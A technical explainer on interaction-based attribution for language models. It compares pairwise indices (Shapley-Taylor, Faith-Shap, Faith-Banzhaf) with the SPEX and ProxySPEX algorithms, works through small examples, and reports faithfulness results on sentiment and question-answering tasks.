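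The legal study suggests how people might use a short list to check a model's grounds for a judgment. Sixteen legal experts and volunteers marked which phrases in a case were relevant to the judgment. In one case, a model correctly judged that Andy had committed assault, but its score also depended on phrases such as "with a shovel" and "death", which described what another man, Bob, did. The study concludes that over half of the interactions it examined were unreasonable grounds for the judgment.

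That conclusion depends on a strict rule that counts an AND interaction as unreliable if it contains any phrase about the wrong person, even if the interaction's effect is to discount what that person did. A model has to process the phrases about Bob's actions to discount them.

### SPEX: finding large groups with coded masks

The studies from Zhang's group mostly use about ten words at a time because their method needs every masked version of the input. SPEX, the algorithm by Kang and colleagues, handles more than 1,000 words. It uses ideas from error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a damaged signal, to identify which words form an important group.

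The "never fails" example is small enough to show the principle. First run the model with both words masked, then with both kept. The outputs are 0 and 2. Half their sum is 1, and half their difference is −1. Each of these two numbers combines two Fourier coefficients:

F(none) + F(never, fails) = −0.25 + 1.25 = 1

F(never) + F(fails) = −0.75 − 0.25 = −1

This mixing is called aliasing. To separate the coefficients, switch "fails" to its opposite state in both masks, so that the model sees only "fails" and then only "never". The outputs are −2 and −1, and the same calculation gives

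F(none) − F(never, fails) = −0.25 − 1.25 = −1.5

F(never) − F(fails) = −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5

Every coefficient whose group contains "fails" has changed sign. The first total went from positive to negative, so its largest coefficient must belong to a group that contains "fails", which is the pair. The second total stayed negative, so its largest coefficient is the one for "never". Undoing the sign change for the pair and then averaging the two measurements gives the correct values of 1.25 and −0.75.

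With only two words this takes all four masked versions, so it saves nothing. The saving comes with longer texts. For 100 words, SPEX works in these steps:

1. **Coded masks.** SPEX creates 256 masks from eight on/off switches, with each word's state depending on a random combination of the switches. This gives 256 totals, each of which mixes 2^92 Fourier coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many of the totals will contain just one of them.
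2. **Shifts.** It repeats the 256 masks 40 times, each time switching a different set of words to the opposite state. A total dominated by one group changes sign when that group contains an odd number of the switched words. SPEX does all this with three independent sets of masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 model runs.
3. **Decoding.** The 40 signs form a pattern. SPEX chooses the shifts according to a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications, so that each group of up to five words has its own pattern. There are about 79 million such groups among 100 words, but the decoder calculates the right one from the pattern without checking them all.
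4. **Message passing.** Once SPEX has found a group, it subtracts that group's estimated coefficient from the totals in all three sets of masks. A total that contained two large coefficients may now contain only one, which the decoder can identify. The algorithm repeats this until it finds no more groups.

SPEX finds smaller groups more easily because its decoder can tolerate more wrong signs for them. For the basic decoder, the number of words in the group plus the number of wrong signs must not exceed five. It can recover a pair despite three wrong signs, but it can recover a five-word group only if every sign is correct. SPEX also uses an improved decoder that gives less weight to unclear signs and can sometimes correct more errors. Even so, "groups of any size" means groups of up to about five words in practice. Kang and colleagues chose this limit because most of the important groups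 had fewer than five words.

In a set of Wikipedia passages with 128 sentences, SPEX ranked one group of three sentences as the most important of 341,376 possible triples. These were exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for answering the question. The agreement makes the explanation plausible, though people and models could need different sentences. It is hard to imagine a table of pairwise interactions identifying this triple.

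Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX fails when the Fourier coefficients are not sparse. If most totals contain several large coefficients, the signs no longer identify a single group. An earlier algorithm of the same kind failed on every problem they tried until they adapted it to real model outputs. For short texts, they suggest using regression to fit all groups up to a chosen size instead of searching.

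Their counts also show that sparsity depends on length. For film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX kept 370 coefficients on average, or 37% of all possible groups. A table of all the words and pairs would be shorter, with at most 121 terms, including the constant. For reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words, SPEX kept only 82 coefficients on average, fewer than the number of words. Part of the decline probably reflects missed effects, since the surrogate's R² also falls with length.

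### ProxySPEX: learning the groups from random masks

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. ProxySPEX, by Butler and colleagues, reaches the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many runs. It starts with ordinary random masks instead of coded ones. The main experiments used between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) masks, which would be about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 words.

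ProxySPEX then trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's output from the mask. Each tree makes a series of checks for which words are present, then outputs a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error. A tree that makes at most three checks in a row can represent interactions among up to three words.

The Fourier coefficients of a tree can be calculated without running the language model again. At a question about one word, let L(S) be the coefficient of a group S in the branch where the word is masked, and R(S) its coefficient in the branch where the word is kept. Joining the branches gives

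- (L(S) + R(S))/2 for the group S, and
- (L(S) − R(S))/2 for S with the word added.

Suppose a tree splits first on "fails" and then on "never". In the invented example, the coefficient of "never" is 0.5 when "fails" is masked and −2 when "fails" is kept. The formulas give (0.5 − 2)/2 = −0.75 for "never" and (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 for the pair, as before. ProxySPEX applies these formulas to every tree, adds up the results and keeps the largest coefficients. It can also refit them to the model's outputs.

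Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the full set from the trees, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for images with captions. Using all single words and pairs would take far more coefficients, 32,897 for a 256-word review. But the 200 coefficients were compared with the full set from the trees, so both are missing anything the trees failed to learn.

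### Large groups usually come with smaller ones

ProxySPEX works because the important groups tend to be hierarchical, meaning a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among some of the same words. To measure this, Butler and colleagues used SPEX to find the Fourier coefficients for 20 inputs from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, continuing until R² was above 0.9. They then took the groups with the largest coefficients, removed one word at a time from each, and checked whether the smaller group was also on the list. On average, more than 80% of the smaller groups were.

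The 80% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it also counts single words. Removing the only word from a one-word group leaves the empty group, which is on the list whenever the constant is large. A list of ten with the constant, seven single words and two pairs made of other words would score 80%, even though none of the words in those pairs is listed individually. A more convincing result is that one can build up nearly all groups by adding one word at a time without leaving the list. SPEX does not assume a hierarchy, so this result was not built into the search. However, it comes from only 20 inputs and two tasks.

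Boosted trees are good at finding such hierarchies because they choose one split at a time. If "never" matters by itself, a tree is likely to split on it early, and a later split can then capture how its effect depends on "fails". Choosing splits this way causes problems when a large group has no smaller effects to guide the early splits. Butler and colleagues tested this with an artificial function made of ten random five-word groups, and the trees did poorly. A hierarchical list from ProxySPEX is therefore weak evidence that the model has no isolated large groups.

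The hierarchy helps pairwise explanations because, if larger interacting groups usually contain pairs that also interact, a table of pairs can show where to look for the larger groups. Archipelago is based on the same idea. The larger groups are still needed, however. In the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the three-word term builds on a pair, which builds on a single word. The three terms are uncorrelated and equally large, so the best pairwise surrogate misses a third of the variance.

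The traces can also be misleading. Suppose that three words affect the output only when all three are present, so that the triple has the only nonzero Möbius coefficient. In Fourier form, all eight subsets of the three words have coefficients of equal size. The list would look perfectly hierarchical, and its three pairs would look important, although no pair has any effect without the third word.

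## What a pairwise explanation reports when three words act together

The traces that a three-word group leaves in its pairs also appear in a pairwise explanation. A hypothetical classifier that detects the good-luck wish "break a leg" can illustrate this. It outputs 1 if "break", "a" and "leg" all remain in the sentence and 0 otherwise. The triple's Möbius coefficient is 1, and every other coefficient is zero.

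Game theorists call this a unanimity game, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* describes it as determined by a single pure interaction. The example matters for real models because every value function is a sum of such games, each multiplied by its group's Möbius coefficient, and the pair indices are linear. A triple with a coefficient of c therefore adds c times the scores below to the rest of the explanation.

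### Three sets of scores for one rule

Shapley-Taylor scores each single word by its effect when all the other words are masked, which is 0 here. The interaction between a pair such as "break" and "leg" is 1 if "a" is present and 0 if it is masked. The index averages this interaction over random orderings of the words, counting "a" as present when it comes before both words in the pair. That happens in a third of the orderings, so the pair scores 1/3, as do the other two pairs.

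Faith-Shap looks for the best-fitting scores that match the model exactly on the full and the fully masked sentence. The three words play identical roles, so each gets the same score w and each pair the same score p. An exact match on the full sentence requires 3w + 3p = 1, or p = 1/3 − w. The surrogate then predicts w when one of the three words remains and 2w + p = w + 1/3 when two remain. Both outputs should be 0, and with three words the two cases have equal weight, so the best w minimises

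w² + (w + 1/3)².

The minimum is halfway between 0 and −1/3, at w = −1/6, so p = 1/2. The direct formula that Kim and Lee use gives the same numbers.

The Faith-Banzhaf surrogate keeps the Fourier terms up to order two. With x equal to −1 for a kept word and +1 for a masked one,

v = 1/8 · (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃).

Multiplying this out gives eight terms of size 1/8. The surrogate leaves out only −1/8 · x₁x₂x₃, so it differs from the model by 1/8 on every mask. Converted back into scores, the surrogate has a constant of 1/8, a score of −1/4 for each word and a score of 1/2 for each pair.

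| How many of the three words remain | Model | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 |
| one | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | −1/8 |
| two | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |
| R² under random masking | – | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

The Faith-Banzhaf value is 6/7, because its squared errors on the eight masks add up to 8/64 = 1/8 and the squared differences between the model's outputs and their average add up to 7/8. Adding more words to the sentence does not change these figures, because all three indices assign zero to words that never affect the output.

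No other choice of scores can remove the error. The constant, the word scores and the pair scores all cancel in the signed sum that defines a triple's Möbius coefficient, so every pairwise surrogate has a triple coefficient of 0, while the model's is 1. The surrogate's errors on the eight masks, with the same signs, must add up to 1. Shapley-Taylor puts the whole error on the three versions with two words, Faith-Shap divides it between the versions with one word and those with two, and Faith-Banzhaf spreads it evenly over all eight. At least one error must be 1/8 or larger in size, or c/8 for a triple of strength c. Faith-Banzhaf's errors are all exactly that size, so its largest error is the smallest possible in this example.

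### Adding up to the output is not faithfulness

The Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores each add up to 1, the model's output for the full sentence, but this doesn't guarantee a match when words are removed. For "break" and "leg" without "a", Shapley-Taylor predicts 1/3 and Faith-Shap predicts 1/6, while the model's output is 0.

Tsai and colleagues give a more extreme example. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them, so a lone person produces nothing. A larger group of s people produces s units of value, minus 0.2 for each pair in the group, because some pairs don't cooperate. Five people produce 5 − 2 = 3 units, but all eleven produce 11 − 11 = 0. Because a lone person and the full group both produce nothing, Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of exactly zero. These scores add up to the full group's output, but they wrongly predict zero for every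 group of two to ten people. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which also add up to zero apart from rounding. It predicts about 2.84 for five people, close to the true value, but wrongly predicts 0.95 for a lone person. The requirement for two people also creates effects among more than two people, giving every trio a Möbius coefficient of −3.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* defends its method on the reasonable ground that a word's score should mean something by itself. Its example is a function in which each of three features adds 1 when present, and all three together add a further c. The paper's index gives each feature 1 and divides c equally among the three pairs, which the paper argues is what an explanation should do. Faith-Shap gives each feature 1 − c/6. If c is 12, a feature that adds 1 when it appears alone gets a score of −1. Faith-Shap's score of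 −1/6 for "leg" in "break a leg" can likewise be misread as evidence that the word counts against the wish, although it never lowers the output. Faith-Shap adjusts word scores to improve the overall fit, so they don't necessarily show the effect of each word.

The conflict goes beyond these two indices. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system recommends four units of insulin and explains the dose with weights of 1, 1 and 2 for three test results. The doctor asks what the dose would be without the third result. Subtracting its weight gives two units, but the system recommends three and now gives the remaining results a weight of 1.5 each. Each set of weights adds up to the dose it explains, but the two explanations contradict each other.

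Zhang and colleagues prove that this problem is unavoidable when an explanation must come from a class of simple functions that doesn't include the model. If one simple function matched the model on every masked version, it would be the same function as the model, so the model would belong to the simple class. The explanation must therefore either get some predictions wrong or change from one masked version to the next.

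They suggest a weaker requirement, truthfulness, which means that the Fourier coefficients an explanation includes are correct, even if it leaves others out. Faith-Banzhaf meets this requirement for the idiom because its surrogate differs from the model only by the missing triple term. However, the scores that a user usually sees do not have the same guarantee. The Fourier coefficient of "leg" is the same in the model and the surrogate, but its Faith-Banzhaf score is −1/4, even though adding "leg" to a fully masked sentence does not change the model's output.

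### Larger groups and parity

An R² of 6/7 may seem good enough, but it falls quickly as the group grows. If k words must all be present, the model's output expands into 2^k Fourier terms of equal size. One of them is the constant, k belong to single words and k(k−1)/2 to pairs. The largest share of the variance that a pairwise surrogate can explain under random masking is therefore

(k + k(k−1)/2) / (2^k − 1).

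This gives 86% for three words, 67% for four and 48% for five. For ten words it is about 5%.

The typical error need not grow as the share falls. With ten required words, only one random mask in 1,024 produces an output of 1, so a surrogate that always predicted something close to 0 would be nearly right on almost every mask. It would fail on the few that keep all ten words, including the full sentence.

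A pairwise surrogate can explain none of the variation in a model's output, even when only three words are involved. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of the three words remain and 0 otherwise. Its only Fourier terms are the constant and the three-word term, so the best pairwise surrogate under random masking always predicts 1/2. The surrogate's R² and all its word and pair scores are 0. The closest example in ordinary English might be stacked negations, where each "not" reverses the effect of the others. Few sentences contain three negations, and a language model may not treat each one as an exact reversal.

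How much of an effect pairs can capture depends on how much of it also appears in the Fourier terms of smaller groups of words. The order of the effect does not determine this, since the idiom and the parity rule both need three words but pairs capture different amounts of each.

### What a pair score contains when other words are present

The pair scores for "break a leg" are positive although no pair has a Möbius coefficient. The reason is that the indices measure a pair's interaction with various other words present. If T is the set of other words that remain, the interaction of i and j is

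Δ(i,j | T) = Σ a({i,j} ∪ W), summed over every W inside T.

Δ(i,j | T) is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups that contain both i and j and otherwise only words from T. Each of the four outputs in Δ(i,j | T) is itself a sum of Möbius coefficients. A group without i contributes equally to the outputs with and without i, so its coefficient cancels, and the same is true for j. A group that contains both words appears only in v(T,i,j), so its coefficient counts once.

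When two other words a and b are present, for example, the interaction between words i and j is the sum of the coefficients of {i,j}, {i,j,a}, {i,j,b} and {i,j,a,b}. The *Technical Note* calls this a mixture of interactions of different orders and proposes separating them.

A pair score taken in the full sentence includes higher-order effects but doesn't separate them from the pair's own effect. For a pair in a 20-word sentence, the score is the sum of 2^18 = 262,144 Möbius coefficients, only one of which belongs to the pair itself. In the idiom "break a leg", "break" and "leg" score 1 in the full sentence, which looks like a strong pair effect, and 0 when all the other words are masked, which looks like no connection. Readers can see the dependence on "a" only by comparing the two scores.

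The same identity explains why the indices give the idiom's pairs different scores. Suppose that each of the other words stays with probability t. The average interaction of the pair is then

Σ a(S) · t^(|S|−2), summed over every S that contains the pair.

*TN-SHAP-G* (2026) gives the corresponding formula for a single word, where the exponent is |S| − 1. For two words of the idiom, the sum is t, the chance that the third word is present. The Banzhaf index sets t to 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of t equally, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to the middle values. All three give the pair 1/2. Shapley-Taylor gives more weight to small values of t, so it gives the pair 1/3.

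Three of the four indices thus give the same score, although the pair has no effect of its own. If the rule required four words, the pair's interaction would be t², and all four scores would differ: 1/4 for Banzhaf, 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 for Faith-Shap and 1/6 for Shapley-Taylor.

A published explanation has the same ambiguity. Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain how BERT rated film reviews, scoring only single words and pairs. In "I have Never forgot this movie", the pair "Never" and "forgot" scored 0.818, the highest in that review, while each word by itself had a negative score. A high score is plausible for a double negative. By the Faith-Shap formula, though, the pair's score includes half the coefficient of every triple that contains both words and three-tenths of the coefficient of every such group of four, so it is impossible to tell from the score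 alone whether "Never" and "forgot" were enough for BERT or whether it needed "movie" as well.

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes Möbius coefficients as elementary components of indices such as the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. The coefficients always determine the pair scores, but once several coefficients have been added into one score, they cannot be recovered from it.

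### Four uses of an explanation

How much the missing three-word interaction matters depends on the explanation's purpose, which may be to predict the model's output on masked text, choose which words to remove, identify the rule the model follows, or predict the effect of an edit.

R² is the right measure of how well a pairwise explanation predicts masked outputs, and the accuracy lost by omitting the triple depends on the triple's share of the variance. For the idiom, this share is one-seventh. If the user only needs to know whether the output is above 1/2, the omission causes no errors, because the three surrogates in the table are on the correct side of 1/2 for all eight masks. For the parity rule, a pairwise explanation is useless for this purpose.

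Choosing words to remove is easier, because it requires only a good ranking. Removing any one of the idiom's words lowers the output from 1 to 0, and all three surrogates predict a large drop and rank these words above words that have no effect. But they go wrong when the user may remove several words. If the sentence is "break a leg tonight" and "tonight" adds 0.2 by itself, the output is 1.2. With two removals allowed, the best choice is one word of the idiom and "tonight", which lowers the output to 0. Each surrogate instead predicts the largest drop from removing two words of the idiom, which leaves 0.2. The pair scores predict a further drop from removing the second idiom word, even though removing the first already eliminated the idiom's effect.

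Kang and colleagues tested removal on real models by masking the words or sentences that each explanation ranked as most influential. On short film reviews, methods limited to pairs did about as well as SPEX, which can find larger groups. SPEX outperformed all the other methods on two question-answering datasets, for inputs of 32 to 63 words or sentences. That difference may come partly from how the methods estimate their scores, so it doesn't isolate what triples add. The film-review result fits the idiom example, where pairs are enough to find the right words.

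Limiting an explanation to pairs most impairs a reader's ability to identify the rule. A rule for three words specifies eight outputs, one for each combination of present and absent words, but a pairwise explanation has only seven numbers, including the constant, so some different rules must get identical scores. This can happen even with simple rules, as in the following cases, where the three words play identical roles.

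| Rule | Shapley-Taylor (word, pair) | Faith-Shap (word, pair) | Möbius (word, pair, triple) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if all three words remain | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 1 if at least two remain | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 0, 1, −2 |
| 1 if an odd number remain | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1, −2, 4 |
| each word adds 1/3 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0, 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives the same scores whether the model needs all three words or any two of them. Faith-Shap distinguishes those two rules but gives the same scores to the last three rules in the table. A user who sees 1/3 for each word and 0 for each pair would naturally conclude that the words don't interact, which is true only of the last rule. The Möbius coefficients are different for every rule. A surrogate's high R², or the fact that its pairs contain the right words, doesn't help a user tell which rule the model follows.

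Some tests of explanations would miss this kind of failure. In one experiment, Kang and colleagues took the ten groups of sentences that an explanation ranked highest and calculated the average share of each group's sentences that people had marked as necessary to answer a question. A pair gets full marks if people marked both of its sentences, even when the answer needs a third. The measure therefore shows whether an explanation finds relevant sentences, not whether it groups them correctly. Kang and colleagues used it only to compare methods that could score triples.

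Pairwise explanations handle predicting the effect of an edit with a degree of success between those for removal and naming the rule. Deleting "a" from "break a leg" lowers the invented classifier's output by 1. Shapley-Taylor predicts a drop of 2/3, Faith-Shap 5/6 and Faith-Banzhaf 3/4, so all three get the direction right and the size roughly right. If the user then also deletes "leg", the output doesn't change, but the surrogates predict a further drop of 1/4 to 1/3. A writer may never notice the missing three-word interaction after changing only one word, but will encounter it when rewriting a sentence step by step.

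Most edits replace words instead of deleting them, and even a complete list of interactions cannot show what a replacement will do. If someone changes "break a leg" to "break your leg", the full set of Möbius coefficients describes only what happens when a placeholder stands in for "a". The model may respond differently to "your". An explanation of "break leg" also cannot show that inserting "a" would complete the idiom, because the method masks only words that are already in the input.

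## How much of real predictions pairs leave unexplained

A pairwise explanation of a three-word rule can be badly wrong or almost right, so how useful it is in practice depends on how much of a real model's behaviour comes from groups of three or more words. Kang and colleagues measured this while testing SPEX. They explained the same texts with single words only, then with pairs, triples and groups of four, and recorded how much R² rose at each step.

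### Film reviews and questions

The 160 film reviews ranged from 8 to about 2,000 words, with 20 reviews in each of eight length groups. The classifier was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, further trained on sentiment, and the value function was its raw score for "positive".

HotpotQA and DROP are question-answering tasks that require a model to combine information. HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and DROP questions involve adding, counting or sorting things mentioned in a paragraph. The researchers used 100 examples of each. Llama 3.2 3B, the small Meta model that also failed the altered trolley problem, answered each question. The researchers then masked words in the DROP examples and whole sentences in the HotpotQA examples, and the value function measured how probable the model's original answer remained.

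The researchers used Banzhaf values for single words and Faith-Banzhaf scores for larger groups, because these give the best fit at each order under random masking. The table shows the average R² on 10,000 random test masks per text. A dash marks an order they did not run, since they ran only those they considered computationally feasible.

| Text | Single units | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Up to groups of four | SPEX |
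|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | – | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | – | – | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | – | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | – | – | 0.57 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | – | – | 0.58 |

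For reviews of up to 63 words, pairs leave only 4% to 10% of the variance unexplained, and they explain about 70% to 75% of the variance that single words miss. That second figure falls to 40% on the shortest HotpotQA inputs and 34% on DROP.

Even an R² of 0.96 allows noticeable errors on individual masked versions. As a fraction of the typical spread in the model's outputs, the typical error is the square root of the unexplained share. That is about a fifth at an R² of 0.96, nearly a third at 0.90, and about three-fifths at 0.63, the R² for short HotpotQA inputs.

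A high average can also include reviews that pairs explain poorly. If nineteen reviews had an R² of 0.99 and one had 0.39, the average would be 0.96, but a user would still get a poor explanation of the twentieth review.

Because Fourier terms are uncorrelated, the increase from one column to the next approximates each order's share of the variance. For the shortest reviews, 84% comes from single words, 12% from pairs, 3% from triples and 1% from groups of four. For the shortest HotpotQA inputs, the shares are 38%, 25%, 14% and 7%, which leaves 16% for larger groups and errors in the fit.

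This reading is most reliable for texts of up to 11 units, which have at most 2,048 masked versions. The researchers' budget for such texts was 16,128 masks, so the fits included nearly every version, usually several times. Many of the test masks must therefore have repeated versions used in the fit. For these texts, R² measures how well a surrogate of a given order can match the model at best.

The results on short HotpotQA inputs are also good evidence for using a short list of groups of any size. SPEX, which can include groups larger than pairs, kept 108 coefficients on average and reached a faithfulness of 0.87. A pairwise surrogate for 14 sentences is about as long, with 106 coefficients, but pairs reached only 0.63 in this length group.

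### Pairs of sentences and unmasked questions

The HotpotQA figures are computed over sentences, so they do not measure how much pairs of words explain. A sentence's individual score already includes every interaction among its own words, and an interaction between two sentences may depend on two words or many more.

The need for triples of sentences does, however, imply a need for groups of three or more words. If masking a sentence means masking all its words, the Möbius coefficient of three sentences is the sum of the coefficients of all word groups that contain at least one word from each sentence and none from elsewhere. Each of those groups has at least three words, so if the sum is not zero, at least one of them has a higher-order effect. The 14% share for triples does not carry over to words, because masking random words produces different texts from masking random sentences.

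The question stayed in the prompt on both HotpotQA and DROP, so any interaction between a word in the question and words in the passage counts as one order lower than it would if the question could be masked too. For example, if an answer depends on "not" in the question together with two words in the passage, the experiment would record a pair instead of a three-word interaction. In Qin and colleagues' egg-laying question, masking only the passage would have reduced the four-word group to a single word, "dogs".

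Comparisons between the tasks need care because reviews and questions differ in the model and the value function as well as in the kind of reasoning, and HotpotQA also differs in its units. The gap between 0.90 for reviews and 0.53 for DROP at the same length fits the idea that answering questions relies more on larger groups, but it might partly reflect the use of DistilBERT's raw score for reviews and the probability of a whole answer for DROP.

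### Variance that no method explains

On DROP, pairs leave 47% of the variance unexplained. SPEX, the best available explanation, can find groups of up to about five words and still leaves 42% unexplained. The large share that pairs miss on this task is therefore not strong evidence for larger groups, since SPEX misses most of it too.

Nobody knows what the remaining 42% consists of. It could come from many small interactions, each too weak for SPEX to detect, or from groups of more than five words. Checking directly is infeasible, because even a 32-word paragraph has more than four billion masked versions. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that higher-order effects account for 47% of the model's behaviour on DROP, with a small allowance for errors in the pair scores, but no one can yet name the groups responsible for most of that share.

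On HotpotQA, the advantage of SPEX disappears as the inputs get longer. With 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX reaches 0.67 against 0.66 for pairs. With 32 to 63 sentences, pairs are slightly ahead, at 0.59 against 0.57. But the surrogate with all the triples reaches 0.72 with 16 to 31 sentences, so triples still explain at least some variance that SPEX misses. SPEX kept only 96 coefficients on average in this group.

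The figure of 0.72 probably understates the contribution of triples. For 31 sentences, a pairwise surrogate has 497 coefficients and one with triples has 4,992, and Kang and colleagues estimated each from 21,504 masks. In ordinary regression, estimation error would add about 2% to the unexplained variance for pairs and about 30% for triples. They used ridge regression, which reduces this error by shrinking uncertain coefficients, but the larger surrogate is still more vulnerable to it.

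The figures for pairs may also be slightly low. The researchers report that fitting the Fourier terms directly, with a penalty that favours few nonzero coefficients, usually gave a higher R² than Faith-Banzhaf at the same maximum order.

With fewer masks, adding interaction orders can make a surrogate fit worse. When the researchers cut the number of masks to a sixteenth, surrogates with triples or groups of four often had too little data to fit well, while SPEX often did better than both the single-word and pairwise surrogates.

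### Other pair scores do worse

The column for pairs shows how faithful pairwise scores can be when they are chosen for random masking. Many users will instead see Faith-Shap or Shapley-Taylor scores, which can be much less faithful by the same measure.

| Text | Faith-Banzhaf pairs | Faith-Shap pairs | Shapley-Taylor pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
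| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.90 | 0.82 | −0.30 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.63 | −19.14 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.66 | −2.28 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.59 | 0.32 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.53 | 0.17 | – |

Shapley-Taylor has no figures for the questions because it did not finish within 30 minutes. Faith-Shap gives most weight to versions with almost all or almost none of the text, whereas a random mask keeps about half. This weighting makes little difference when pairs can fit the model well everywhere, as on short reviews. Otherwise, a surrogate that fits the heavily weighted versions may be far off when about half the text is kept. An average as low as −19.14 could also come from a few inputs on which the fit failed completely.

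Adding triples does not reliably improve such scores. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, it raised Faith-Shap's score from 0.89 to 0.95 but lowered Shapley-Taylor's from 0.46 to −710.85. A value that low suggests that the estimation failed, since Shapley-Taylor's interaction estimates come from random samples and a surrogate with thousands of triples adds up thousands of sampling errors.

### Removing words and recovering evidence

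The removal test starts from the full text instead of random fragments, which is closer to what a user usually wants explained. For a given number r, the surrogate picks the r words or sentences whose removal it expects to change the output most. The researchers then remove them and calculate

|v(full text) − v(text after removal)| / |v(full text)|.

Pairs matched SPEX on reviews but not on the two question-answering tasks. The HotpotQA result is surprising because pairs had a slightly higher R² than SPEX at the same length, 32 to 63 sentences.

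A surrogate with a high R² can still lead to the wrong choice of which sentence to remove. Suppose that three sentences each state the answer to a question and together contribute 1 to the output as long as at least one remains, while a fourth sentence always adds 0.2. The best pairwise surrogate under random masking has an R² of 0.87. Yet it predicts that removing one of the three redundant sentences would change the output by 0.25, more than the 0.2 for the fourth sentence. If the goal is to change the output as much as possible by removing one sentence, the surrogate's predictions favor a redundant one, whose removal leaves the model's output unchanged. An explanation that included the three-way interaction would correctly identify the fourth sentence.

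On the question-answering tasks, a few confident answers could dominate an average of the removal scores. The score divides by the value function, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of its answer. A drop in value from −0.01 to −1 gives a score of 99, while a drop from −0.5 to −1.5 gives 2.

On HotpotQA, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX's top ten groups contained, on average, a higher share of human-marked sentences than those of Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, regardless of the number of masks. SPEX came close to its best score with relatively few masks. The other two methods included triples, since no question needed more than three sentences, so the result provides no evidence about pairs.

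Adding a pairwise method would not have been very informative either. Suppose people marked three sentences. In a list of ten groups limited to single sentences and pairs, six groups can be fully marked and the other four half marked, for a maximum score of 0.8. If triples are allowed, seven can be fully marked and the other three two-thirds marked, for a maximum of 0.9. An explanation could therefore miss the one triple that matters and still score almost as high.

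### Longer texts

The comparison by interaction order only covers inputs of up to 63 words or sentences. For longer inputs, Kang and colleagues compared SPEX only with methods that score single units. Each cell in the table below gives R² for the single-unit Banzhaf surrogate, then for SPEX.

| Words or sentences | Reviews | HotpotQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64–127 | 0.66, 0.87 | 0.53, 0.63 | 0.30, 0.51 |
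| 128–255 | 0.63, 0.82 | – | 0.43, 0.67 |
| 256–511 | 0.62, 0.76 | – | 0.44, 0.48 |
| 512–1,023 | 0.61, 0.73 | – | 0.48, 0.55 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59, 0.71 | – | – |

SPEX is ahead in every cell, so interactions matter for longer texts as well, but the table doesn't show whether pairs alone would have produced the same gains. In shorter reviews, pairs closed slightly more than two-thirds of the gap left by single words. If they closed two-thirds of it in reviews of 64 to 127 words, their R² would be about 0.89, a little above that of SPEX. This figure is extrapolated from three length groups, but it could be measured fairly easily, because a pairwise surrogate for 100 words has 5,051 coefficients and the researchers already had 31,488 masks for each text of that length.

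Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on longer inputs: 20 reviews and 50 DROP passages of 256 to 512 words, 50 HotpotQA inputs of 64 to 128 sentences, and 50 captioned images. They compared it with a single-word surrogate fitted with LASSO, using 1,000 test masks per input. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful on average across the datasets, depending on the number of training masks.

The effect of extra data is more informative than the size of the gain. As the number of masks grew, the R² of the single-word surrogate levelled off, while that of ProxySPEX kept rising. A surrogate without interactions cannot explain more than the variance due to single words, however much data it has, so the continued rise of ProxySPEX points to real interactions that the single-word surrogate could not represent.

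ProxySPEX also did better in the removal test, which used an exact optimisation method to find the set of words whose removal its surrogate predicted would change the output most. These words had over 20% more influence on the output than those chosen using single-word scores. SPEX beat the single-word surrogate only on reviews, because it had too few masks on the other datasets. This suggests that its small gains on long DROP passages, such as the rise from 0.44 to 0.48, may understate how much interactions contribute.

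None of these results separates the effects of pairs from those of larger groups, because the ProxySPEX study includes no pairwise surrogate. Butler and colleagues explain that existing programs for computing pair scores list every possible interaction, which they considered infeasible at these lengths. That is understandable for a 256-word review, where a pairwise surrogate would have about twice as many coefficients as the largest number of masks they used. It is less convincing for the shortest HotpotQA inputs. With 64 sentences, the surrogate would have 2,081 coefficients and up to 3,072 masks to fit them, and LASSO can handle a problem of that size.

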